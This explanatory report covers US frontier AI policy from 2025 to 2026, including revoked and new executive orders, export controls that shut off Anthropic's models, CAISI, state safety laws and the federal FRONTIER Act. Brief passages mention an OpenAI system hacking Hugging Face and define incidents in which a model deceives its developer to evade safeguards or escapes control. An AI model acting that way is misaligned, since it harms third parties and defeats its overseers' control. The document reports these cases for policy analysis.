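# US federal policy on frontier AI since 2025, and who gets access to the models

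## Frontier AI and the powers of the US government

US federal policy on frontier AI covers the most capable general-purpose AI models, the companies that train them, and the terms on which people, firms and governments may use them. Congress has passed no statute regulating these models. Presidents and agencies have acted through executive orders, export controls, purchasing decisions and agreements with the companies. Where they needed legal force, they relied on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes.

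Joe Biden's administration began collecting information about the largest AI projects in January 2024. Donald Trump revoked the order behind that effort on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and promised to remove obstacles to American developers. But in June 2026 his administration asked developers to show their strongest models to the government before release. Ten days later it used export controls to bar foreigners from two models made by the American company Anthropic, which then switched them off for everyone.

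### What counts as a frontier model

The usual definition of frontier AI comes from the British government, which needed one for the AI Safety Summit it hosted in 2023. *Frontier AI capabilities and risks* defines it as general-purpose models with a broad range of abilities that equal or surpass those of the best models of the day, so a model that qualifies now may no longer qualify a year later. The definition excludes narrow systems, however powerful, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins.

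Legislators want a measurable definition of frontier AI, and most have chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), written for the think tank Third Way, compares their thresholds. The European Union set its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, while California and New York chose 10²⁶, ten times as many. Such thresholds become less useful over time, and at least 30 models had passed the European one by June 2025. Sexton would prefer that officials define the frontier by what models can do and revise the definition as models improve. The Trump administration has since created a capability-based category, the "covered frontier model", which is narrower and applies to models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold.

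Three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, lead the field, and the term "frontier lab" usually refers to them. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), adds Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft as American developers of frontier models, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as Chinese ones. Of the seven models on Sexton's list for May 2026, five were from American companies, one was from DeepSeek and one was from Mistral of France. An order to a few American firms can therefore cover most, but not all, frontier models.

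### How customers reach a model, and what a government can cut off

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Who controls access to the model depends on who holds that file.

Most people use a model through a company's own app, such as ChatGPT or Claude. The app sends each question to servers that the company owns or rents, and the weights stay on those servers. Businesses more often connect their own software to the model through an application programming interface (API), either directly or through a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). They don't hold the weights either. Some models have open weights, which users can download. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run such a model without its maker's permission.

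A government with authority over the developer can shut down a model's app and API with a single order. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models late that day (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Fortune, 2026). The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones. Buying access through a cloud provider gave no protection. AWS said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", the British broadcaster LBC reported.

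A government can try to stop a developer from publishing its next model, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. The Biden administration did not try to control published weights even in the AI Diffusion Rule, its export regulation of January 2025. The rule's weight controls applied only to certain advanced closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, according to the law firm Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

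The federal government's practical power to shut off a hosted model is clearer than its legal power to do so. For years the Commerce Department advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no underlying code or technology was transferred. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that three advisory opinions saying this, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, were still on the department's website when it issued the June order. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill then before Congress, would give the department the authority it appeared to assume it already had.

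### Six instruments of federal power

| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president | Federal agencies; companies only where the Constitution or a statute supplies the power | Any later president can revoke it by signature |
| Agency rule | An agency to which Congress has delegated power | Everyone within the rule's scope | The agency normally has to issue another rule |
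| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Everyone within its scope, the government included | Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down |
| Export licence requirement | The Commerce Department, by general rule or by letter to one company | Exporters within the rule's scope, or the company that receives the letter | The department can withdraw a letter at once; a rule takes longer |
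| Procurement condition | The agency that is buying | Companies that want the contract | The agency changes its terms or a court sets them aside |
| Voluntary agreement | An agency and a company together | Neither side in court | Either side walks away |

Executive orders are quick to issue but easy to overturn. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, a Congressional Research Service guide, explains that an order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on a delegation from Congress. According to Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026), courts would quickly block a president from requiring companies to obtain a licence before releasing a model unless a statute authorised it. Trump cited no such statute in Executive Order 14409, which set up the pre-release review of June 2026, and he expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

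Rules are harder to make and undo. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule and would not enforce it. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, decided that this announcement was itself a rule of the kind agencies must submit to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the original rule remained legally in effect.

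A statute is the most lasting form of federal policy, but there is none on frontier AI. Since 2017, members of Congress have introduced hundreds of bills that mention artificial intelligence. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025. None of those laws gave an agency broad power to regulate the technology. Around August 2026, the news service The Center Square reported that no federal AI framework had left committee in either chamber.

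Export licensing is the federal power closest to an off switch. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that controls exports of civilian goods and technology with military uses, can notify a single company by letter that it now needs a licence for particular exports. Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce has used such letters fairly often to stop chips and chipmaking equipment from reaching particular buyers in China, and it does not publish them. A licence requirement can also apply to people inside the United States, because the law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national there as a "deemed export".

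Such a letter faces few checks. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the June 2026 letter and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported. The department withdrew the controls just as easily after 18 days.

The government has influence over AI companies as a customer. A company that refuses its terms can lose the sale and may face consequences beyond that contract. In early 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", according to a Reuters report in Arab News, *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026), and the two sides went to court over the label.

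A company may have strong reasons to go along with a voluntary agreement, even though such agreements look like the government's weakest instrument. Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6, at the government's request, to a small group of "trusted partners", organisations allowed to use a model before the public. The Center for American Progress calls the resulting system de facto licensing, meaning review that is voluntary in law but that companies cannot safely decline. It bases this on the timing and on an inference about what OpenAI feared. OpenAI described the limit as a short-term step towards a wider release, which the administration cleared within two weeks. Both accounts fit the facts, and in either case the company waited for the government's approval.

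### The position on 19 January 2025

On the last full day of Biden's presidency, most federal policy on frontier AI rested on Executive Order 14110, which he had signed on 30 October 2023. The order gave more than 100 tasks to over 50 agencies. For frontier labs, its most important part was a reporting duty that Biden told the Commerce Department to impose under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industries on which national defence depends.

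The duty applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models". The Federal Register (2023) defines these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform at a high level, or could easily be modified to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security. The examples include helping non-experts to make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks and evading human control. Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and how the models performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out harmful behaviour.

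Until the department wrote better criteria, the threshold for reporting a model was 10²⁶ operations of training compute, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report them. At full capacity, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in 10⁶ seconds, about eleven and a half days, but real training runs use only part of the theoretical capacity and take longer. The order was aimed at the next generation of models. No model in use in October 2023 had reportedly reached 10²⁶ operations, and an analysis updated in May 2025 found only one that had, Grok-3 from Elon Musk's company xAI.

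The government collected less information than the order called for. On 26 January 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. In September it proposed a rule (Federal Register, 2024) that would have required developers to report every quarter on their current work and their plans for the next six months. The rule was still a proposal when Biden left office. Even a final version would have required companies only to inform the government, not to wait for its permission.

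Testing was voluntary. The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up within its standards agency, NIST, after Biden's order, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The agreements allowed the institute to examine major new models before and after release and to suggest safety improvements, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* (2024). They were not legally binding, according to Jackson's TechRepublic article *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies two other gaps: the agreements left out the other frontier developers and did not provide for publishing the results. The reporting duty lapsed on 20 January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's order, but the institute continued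 under Trump and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

### Two postures, often in the same hands

Accelerationists want the government to speed AI development and impose few restrictions, mainly to keep the United States ahead of China. Vice President JD Vance argued for this approach in Paris in February 2025, promising a plan that "avoids an overly precautionary regulatory regime". Supporters of safety-oriented regulation want developers to be legally required to test models, report incidents and prevent severe harm, with a public body enforcing those requirements. They argue that clear rules would also help business by reducing legal uncertainty and earning public trust. Opponents answer that compliance costs fall hardest on small companies and that existing law already covers many of the risks.

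Few people in power hold only one of these views. Biden imposed reporting duties but also called for American leadership in technology. In his June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump refused to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation" but also sought government access to the strongest models for up to 30 days before developers share them with trusted partners. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) describes the outcome as a "shadow AI policy", made company by company without written rules.

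Companies also mix the two. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* (2026) calls for representative government, not private firms alone, to decide how society handles the gravest risks, and for a framework that protects innovation. The Just Security essay on the "chokepoint state" takes the less generous view that large firms welcome loose public oversight because it gives them official approval and keeps smaller rivals out. This claim about motive was made within weeks of Trump's order, before anyone had seen the review in operation, but it helps explain why an industry that campaigns against regulation objected so little to this scheme.

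### Turning points, January 2025 to December 2026

The Trump administration withdrew Biden's AI measures in the first half of 2025 and did not begin to intervene until the spring of 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | Trump takes office and revokes Executive Order 14110 |
| 23 January 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14179 and calls for an AI action plan |
| 13 May 2025 | The Commerce Department announces that it is rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule |
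| July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan |
| March 2026 | The Defense Department labels Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
| April 2026 | Anthropic announces Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409, creating voluntary pre-release review |
| 12 June 2026 | Export controls lead Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide |
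| 26 June 2026 | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request |
| 30 June 2026 | The Commerce Department withdraws the controls on Anthropic's models |
| Early August 2026 | The administration reportedly completes its review framework and keeps it secret |
| 29 September 2026 | Six AI companies sign voluntary safety commitments at the White House |

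## What the administration withdrew in 2025 and what it put in place

### The end of Executive Order 14110

On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's AI order by signing *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). The AI order was one of 78 entries on a list that also included Biden orders on subjects from migration to Arctic drilling. In the introduction, Trump attacked diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism", but he gave no reason for revoking the AI order.

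The White House gave its reasons for withdrawing Biden's order later. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, it wrote that the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". In December, in *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), Trump called the order an "attempt to paralyze this industry". The July wording is more accurate, because the order had required developers to report to the government but not to get its permission. The objection was therefore mainly to rules that might have followed.

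The revocation ended the reporting duties of frontier labs and of companies with the largest computing clusters. The revoked order was also the basis for the quarterly reporting rule that BIS had proposed in 2024.

The revocation did not automatically undo what agencies had already done under Biden's order. Trump told two senior advisers to review those actions and rescind, replace or amend them. Biden's order had also amended a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, first declared in 2015, and Trump told Congress in March 2025 that the emergency remained in effect. A separate Biden order on AI infrastructure, signed six days before he left office, lasted until 23 July 2025, according to the legal database Counsel Stack.

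The revocation did not affect the AI Safety Institute's voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and cooperation continued under Trump. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, credited the institute's successor, CAISI, with partnerships with "the key leading AI labs" in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), but he did not say how many models CAISI had tested or what the companies had changed as a result.

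### Executive Order 14179

Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Its text refers to Biden's order as already revoked, though many accounts, and Trump himself in December 2025, credit the new order with ending it.

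The new order gave instructions to officials and did not itself impose or lift any duty on companies. Trump's advisers on science, AI and national security had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that might hinder the new policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those measures, or propose doing so. Until those changes could be made, they had to grant every exemption the existing rules allowed. These instructions applied only as far as the law permitted, and the order gave companies no right to sue an agency that kept a rule they disliked.

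Trump kept some rules for the government's own use of AI. He gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House, 60 days to revise two Biden-era memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. He also gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

### Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance presented the new policy to other governments on 11 February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, the theme of an earlier summit. According to Roll Call's transcript, *Remarks* (2025), he promised to keep American AI the world's "gold standard", avoid regulation that could kill a young industry, keep AI free of ideological bias and use it to create jobs.

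Vance argued against regulation partly on competition grounds, saying that restrictions would favour established companies because small firms struggle to pay for compliance. He cited the European Union's data protection law, which had led some companies to block European users. He also said, in a line that many newspapers repeated, that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". According to The Washington Times (2025), he said it would be won by building power plants and chip factories.

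Vance also promised in the speech that the administration would ensure the most powerful AI systems were built in the United States with American chips. He warned foreign governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and said the administration would block efforts by authoritarian governments to steal AI and use it for military or intelligence purposes (transcript in Grabien, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*).

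Vance refused to sign the summit's final declaration, Deseret News (2025) reported, citing Reuters.

### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". He also said CAISI would keep AI systems "secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School the next day, found this language somewhat contradictory.

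The change did not remove any legal duties from companies, because the institute never had the power to impose them. CAISI stayed inside NIST and kept most of the institute's technical work. Its mandate covers voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified testing for national security risks, and guidelines for making AI systems more secure. MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

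Lutnick did change the emphasis, telling CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". His examples omit a model's ability to evade human control, which Biden's order had named among the dangers, although "such as" leaves room for it. CAISI also gained tasks related to rivalry with other countries. It compares American and foreign models, looks for hidden backdoors in the foreign ones, and represents the United States in opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

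CAISI has a broad mandate but received only $10 million in the 2026 federal budget, according to *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research* (Almeida, 2026). It has also had trouble keeping a director. The administration first chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), a report for the conservative Daily Signal. It then appointed Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July 2026 after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment had always been temporary, and NIST's director took over in the meantime.

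In June 2026 Senator Budd wrote to the White House about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test results. He argued that its findings on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. By 8 November CAISI still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

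The same story, carried by PBS News (*AP sources*, 2026), said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. A testing body that answers to political staff may find it harder to publish an unwelcome result about a favoured company, or a favourable one about a company in dispute with the government. By then the centre also had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In September Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the Commerce Department's page *Super Intelligence* explains.

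### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. Dean Ball, then an adviser in the White House science office (OSTP), was its main staff drafter, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*. More than 10,000 people and organisations had answered a request for ideas. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the proposals use only the tools of the federal government. Trump signed three orders the same day to carry out some of the proposals. The orders covered data centre permits, AI exports and "woke AI" in government.

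Axios (2025) wrote that the plan gave industry "the green light to move as rapidly as it wants". That fairly describes many of its items, but the full text, which the policy database AGORA reproduces as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), also contains a long list of security work. Each of the plan's three pillars contains both kinds of proposal.

| Pillar | Main items that reduce regulation | Main security items |
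|---|---|---|
| Accelerate AI innovation | Repeal federal rules that hinder AI; review past consumer protection cases; consider a state's AI laws when awarding federal funds | Research on interpretability and control; guidelines for testing models; help for labs against hackers and insiders |
| Build American AI infrastructure | Exempt data centres from some environmental reviews; speed up permits; open federal land | High-security data centres; a centre for sharing information about AI threats; plans for responding to AI failures |
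| Lead in international diplomacy and security | Oppose burdensome AI rules in international bodies | Test frontier models for weapons and cyber risks; screen orders for synthetic DNA; tighten chip export controls |

Some items in the first pillar replace one set of government preferences with another. The White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. It also set a new condition for federal contracts by telling agencies to buy large language models only from developers whose systems are "free from top-down ideological bias".

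The White House justified its security items mainly on grounds of national defence. It wrote that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes it hard to trust where lives are at stake. It therefore proposed a programme, led by the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, to improve interpretability (the study of how models produce their outputs), control models better and make them harder to trick. It argued for testing American models because they offer a preview of what adversaries will soon have.

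Most of these items would not be binding. The law firm Steptoe noted that the plan's safety-related proposals took the form of guidance, standards and voluntary evaluations. Biosecurity was an exception, because the White House wanted to require every institution with federal research funding to use synthetic DNA suppliers that screen both orders and customers, so that nobody could easily order the parts of a dangerous virus. It asked for enforcement rather than relying on the suppliers' own assurances.

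### What agencies had done by August 2026

The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) gives the fullest account of the plan's progress. The centre, a Washington think tank, counted 103 recommendations and checked public evidence for each up to 27 August 2026. It found that the administration had completed a public output for seven and partly carried out 54. Work was under way on nine, and the centre could not verify the other 33.

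These figures measure official activity more than results. An agency could earn credit by issuing guidance or asking for public comment. The centre found much less evidence that the plan had trained workers, improved purchasing or brought new infrastructure into use. Some of the 33 unverified items may involve secret work, particularly in national security.

In September 2025, OSTP asked the public which federal rules hindered AI. In December, Trump issued an order against state AI laws he considered obstructive, with a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. The Wilson Center treats these steps as progress, but it lists no major federal AI regulation that OSTP's review had removed. There were few to remove because Congress had never passed a general AI law.

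Model testing went further than most of the security work. CAISI published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute also published a preliminary assessment of the hacking abilities of a third, Kimi K3. The Wilson Center could not tell whether agencies had used the findings in any decision. In July 2026, NIST also announced a testing platform that would use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

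Progress on biosecurity was slower. A 2024 screening framework still applied to federally funded life science, but it relied on suppliers to attest that they followed the rules. The Wilson Center found neither a replacement with the stronger enforcement the White House had wanted nor a system for suppliers to warn one another about suspicious customers. Its review also reports no results from the interpretability programme.

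### Money, land and power

The administration also promoted AI directly. On 24 November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an effort led by the Department of Energy to speed up scientific discovery by combining the national laboratories' supercomputers, research data and AI models. *One Year Later*, from the trade publication GovCIO, lists it among the most significant federal AI projects of the plan's first year but gives no budget for it.

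Agencies have published amounts for other programmes. The Energy Department offered about $1.9 billion for upgrades to the electricity grid, including replacing wires on existing routes with ones that carry more power. That is about 190 times CAISI's reported allocation for 2026. The National Science Foundation announced a $400 million network of automated laboratories that researchers can operate remotely, with $380 million of its own money and the rest from donors. The Labor Department announced about $50 million in retraining grants.

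The government also offered land for data centres. In April 2025, the Energy Department identified 16 possible federal sites, and it later selected four for a first round. Trump's July order on permits opened military land too, according to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. At the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina, officials chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a data centre with its own power supply.

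Two data centre projects, one in Richmond and one in Ohio, joined FAST-41, a federal programme that coordinates permits for large construction projects. The federal energy regulator ordered all six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for connecting data centres and other large users.

The Wilson Center could not yet credit the plan with any finished data centre or additional electricity. It blamed the general difficulty of building infrastructure in the United States more than the administration, and a year is also a short time to build a power line.

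The government was also a growing customer of AI companies. In August 2025 it launched USAi, a service that lets federal agencies try AI tools from several companies at no cost to themselves. A military equivalent, GenAI.mil, had more than 1.5 million users by June 2026, according to the Pentagon.

### Is the policy "hands-off"?

The "hands-off" label for US AI policy dates from the start of Trump's second term, when AP's *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025) contrasted the United States with a Europe that was tightening its rules. The label accurately described what Washington required of frontier labs in 2025. The administration ended the main federal reporting duty and did not replace it with any other general safety duty.

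The administration offered public money and land for AI, and used federal funding and lawsuits to pressure states that regulated it. It also left Biden's export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment largely in place.

The administration saw no contradiction in this. Its website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, describes a race for global dominance in which the country with "the largest AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards. On that view, the government should remove rules that slow American companies, help those companies build, and keep the country's rivals from benefiting. The White House also wrote in the plan that AI was "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". This is a reason not to regulate early, but it leaves open what should happen once models become more dangerous.

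Critics object to the lack of written rules. Axios reported in June 2026 that companies had to deal with personalities and politics as much as policy. Officials were also competing for control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had taken a leading role in the response to Anthropic's models, while the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, thought the Treasury was too involved. A White House spokesperson said the two were working closely together.

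Some of the criticism came from people who had helped make the policy. Dean Ball, who had helped set out the programme to export American AI in the plan a year earlier, told Axios that the government had "arbitrarily and abruptly" removed America's best models from foreign use. He thought this showed that officials no longer cared about the strategy behind the programme.

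## State AI laws and the bills before Congress

### How states came to write the binding rules

After Trump ended the federal reporting duty in January 2025, no American law written for frontier models imposed safety duties on their developers. State legislatures then passed laws that did. A state can regulate companies that do business there unless federal law or the Constitution prevents it, and California is especially well placed to do so because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are headquartered there.

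In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. According to a California Assembly analysis, it would have required developers to write safety protocols before training, build in a way to shut a model down and submit to outside audits. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a state Board of Frontier Models. Governor Gavin Newsom acknowledged the risks but vetoed the bill. In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, which left out the ban and the board and relied mainly on disclosure. Newsom signed it on 29 September.

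### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

New York followed in December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Hochul had negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same |
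| Developers with the heaviest duties | Those with annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent | 72 hours |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The main duty in both states is to publish a safety framework. Under SB 53, a large developer must explain how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, which the California Assembly analysis describes as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The company sets its own risk thresholds and chooses its own safeguards, but it must then follow the framework it publishes. A company with a weak framework can therefore comply with the law. Neither state requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model.

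SB 53 also requires a report with each new model, and large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Internal use matters because a lab may run its strongest model for months before the public sees it.

Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, but the law has already come up in a private case. After an OpenAI system hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a legal advocacy group and a law firm brought a class action in San Francisco. Their main claim is under California's computer crime law. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the group and the firm cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying the system acted autonomously.

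The Illinois legislature also passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, shortly before a new federal proposal appeared in June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

### The moratorium and its 99–1 defeat

Republican leaders in Congress tried to stop state AI laws before any of these three had passed. In May 2025 the House approved a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. The bill contained no federal safety rules to replace them.

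Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money so that it could stay in a budget bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, first agreed with Cruz on a five-year version, then abandoned the deal and moved to delete the whole provision. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

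The margin overstates senators' opposition to preemption, which is federal law overriding state law. Cruz himself voted with the majority once the deal had collapsed. The vote showed that senators would not block state laws for years without replacing them.

House Republican leaders tried again that autumn. They wanted to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. They left it out in early December after members of both parties objected, and Trump then acted without Congress.

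### The order of 11 December 2025

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Trump's order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, directed federal agencies to pressure states through lawsuits and funding, and White House advisers to draft legislation for Congress.

Trump gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Justice Department did so in January 2026. In April the department joined a lawsuit against Colorado by Elon Musk's company xAI. The lawsuit concerned a law on discrimination by automated systems, not catastrophic risk.

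The task force would find SB 53 harder to challenge. The simplest way to defeat a state law is to show that it conflicts with a federal one, but Congress has passed no law on frontier safety. The government would have to rely on the Constitution instead. It could argue that SB 53 places too heavy a burden on trade between states, or that forcing companies to publish risk assessments violates their freedom of speech.

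The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify state AI laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose part of their money from a $42 billion federal broadband programme, and other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their grants. Neither California nor New York repealed its frontier law in response, and Illinois still passed one. The threat may have discouraged other states, but this is hard to detect because a legislature that quietly drops a bill leaves little evidence of why.

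Trump asked for a bill that would set one national framework and override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI. The White House sent Congress its recommendations in March 2026, but Congress had not enacted them by December.

Trump's support for a federal law had also become doubtful. On 30 September 2026, the day after six companies signed the voluntary accord at the White House, Duball reported that the president still opposed federal legislation. His opposition weakens the order's main argument, that a national standard should replace the state laws.

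### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the most developed federal bill, a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act, in early June 2026. Besides frontier models, it covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It would have overridden state laws for three years.

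People who wanted stronger rules criticized the draft. A safety group told reporters that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The House Democratic Commission on AI came out against it within hours, although two other Democrats had joined Trahan in supporting it.

Seven weeks later the sponsors revised the part on frontier models and introduced it separately as the FRONTIER Act. The bill, H.R. 9925, had five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

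The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out duties that grow with the size of the developer. Every company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report with each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents. Such incidents include the theft of model weights, loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safeguards in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe.

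"Large" developers would also have to publish and follow a safety framework, pay for an annual independent audit and register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. A developer is large if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. California's SB 53 defines large developers by revenue alone, so a well-funded young lab with few customers could be large under the federal bill but not in California.

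The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, to hire a private verifier licensed by the government. The verifier would have to report at least every six months on whether the company has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Under the bill, risk is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh it. Applying that test would take a great deal of judgement, since the verifier might have to weigh faster drug research against a small chance of helping someone make a biological weapon.

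The bill has stronger penalties than the state laws. Developers that broke the reporting rules could owe up to $1 million per violation for each day it continued. A report filed ten days late could cost up to $10 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a single violation in California.

It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that neither California nor New York has created. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. A company that ignored an order could face penalties of up to $10 million a day.

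This would become the federal government's only way to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If it had been law in June 2026, it might have forced the Commerce Department to explain its action against Anthropic in writing and defend it at a hearing. But officials could try to avoid those limits by citing another danger, such as foreign espionage, and continuing to use export controls.

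The bill may become weaker over time because the under secretary could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, some of those models could fall below 10²⁶ operations, and Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

### The Senate's bills

Senators produced several proposals in 2026 but did not agree on any of them.

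| Proposal | Sponsors | Main provisions | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (House) | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Reports, audits, private verifiers and emergency orders; overrides state rules on the same subjects | Introduced in July |
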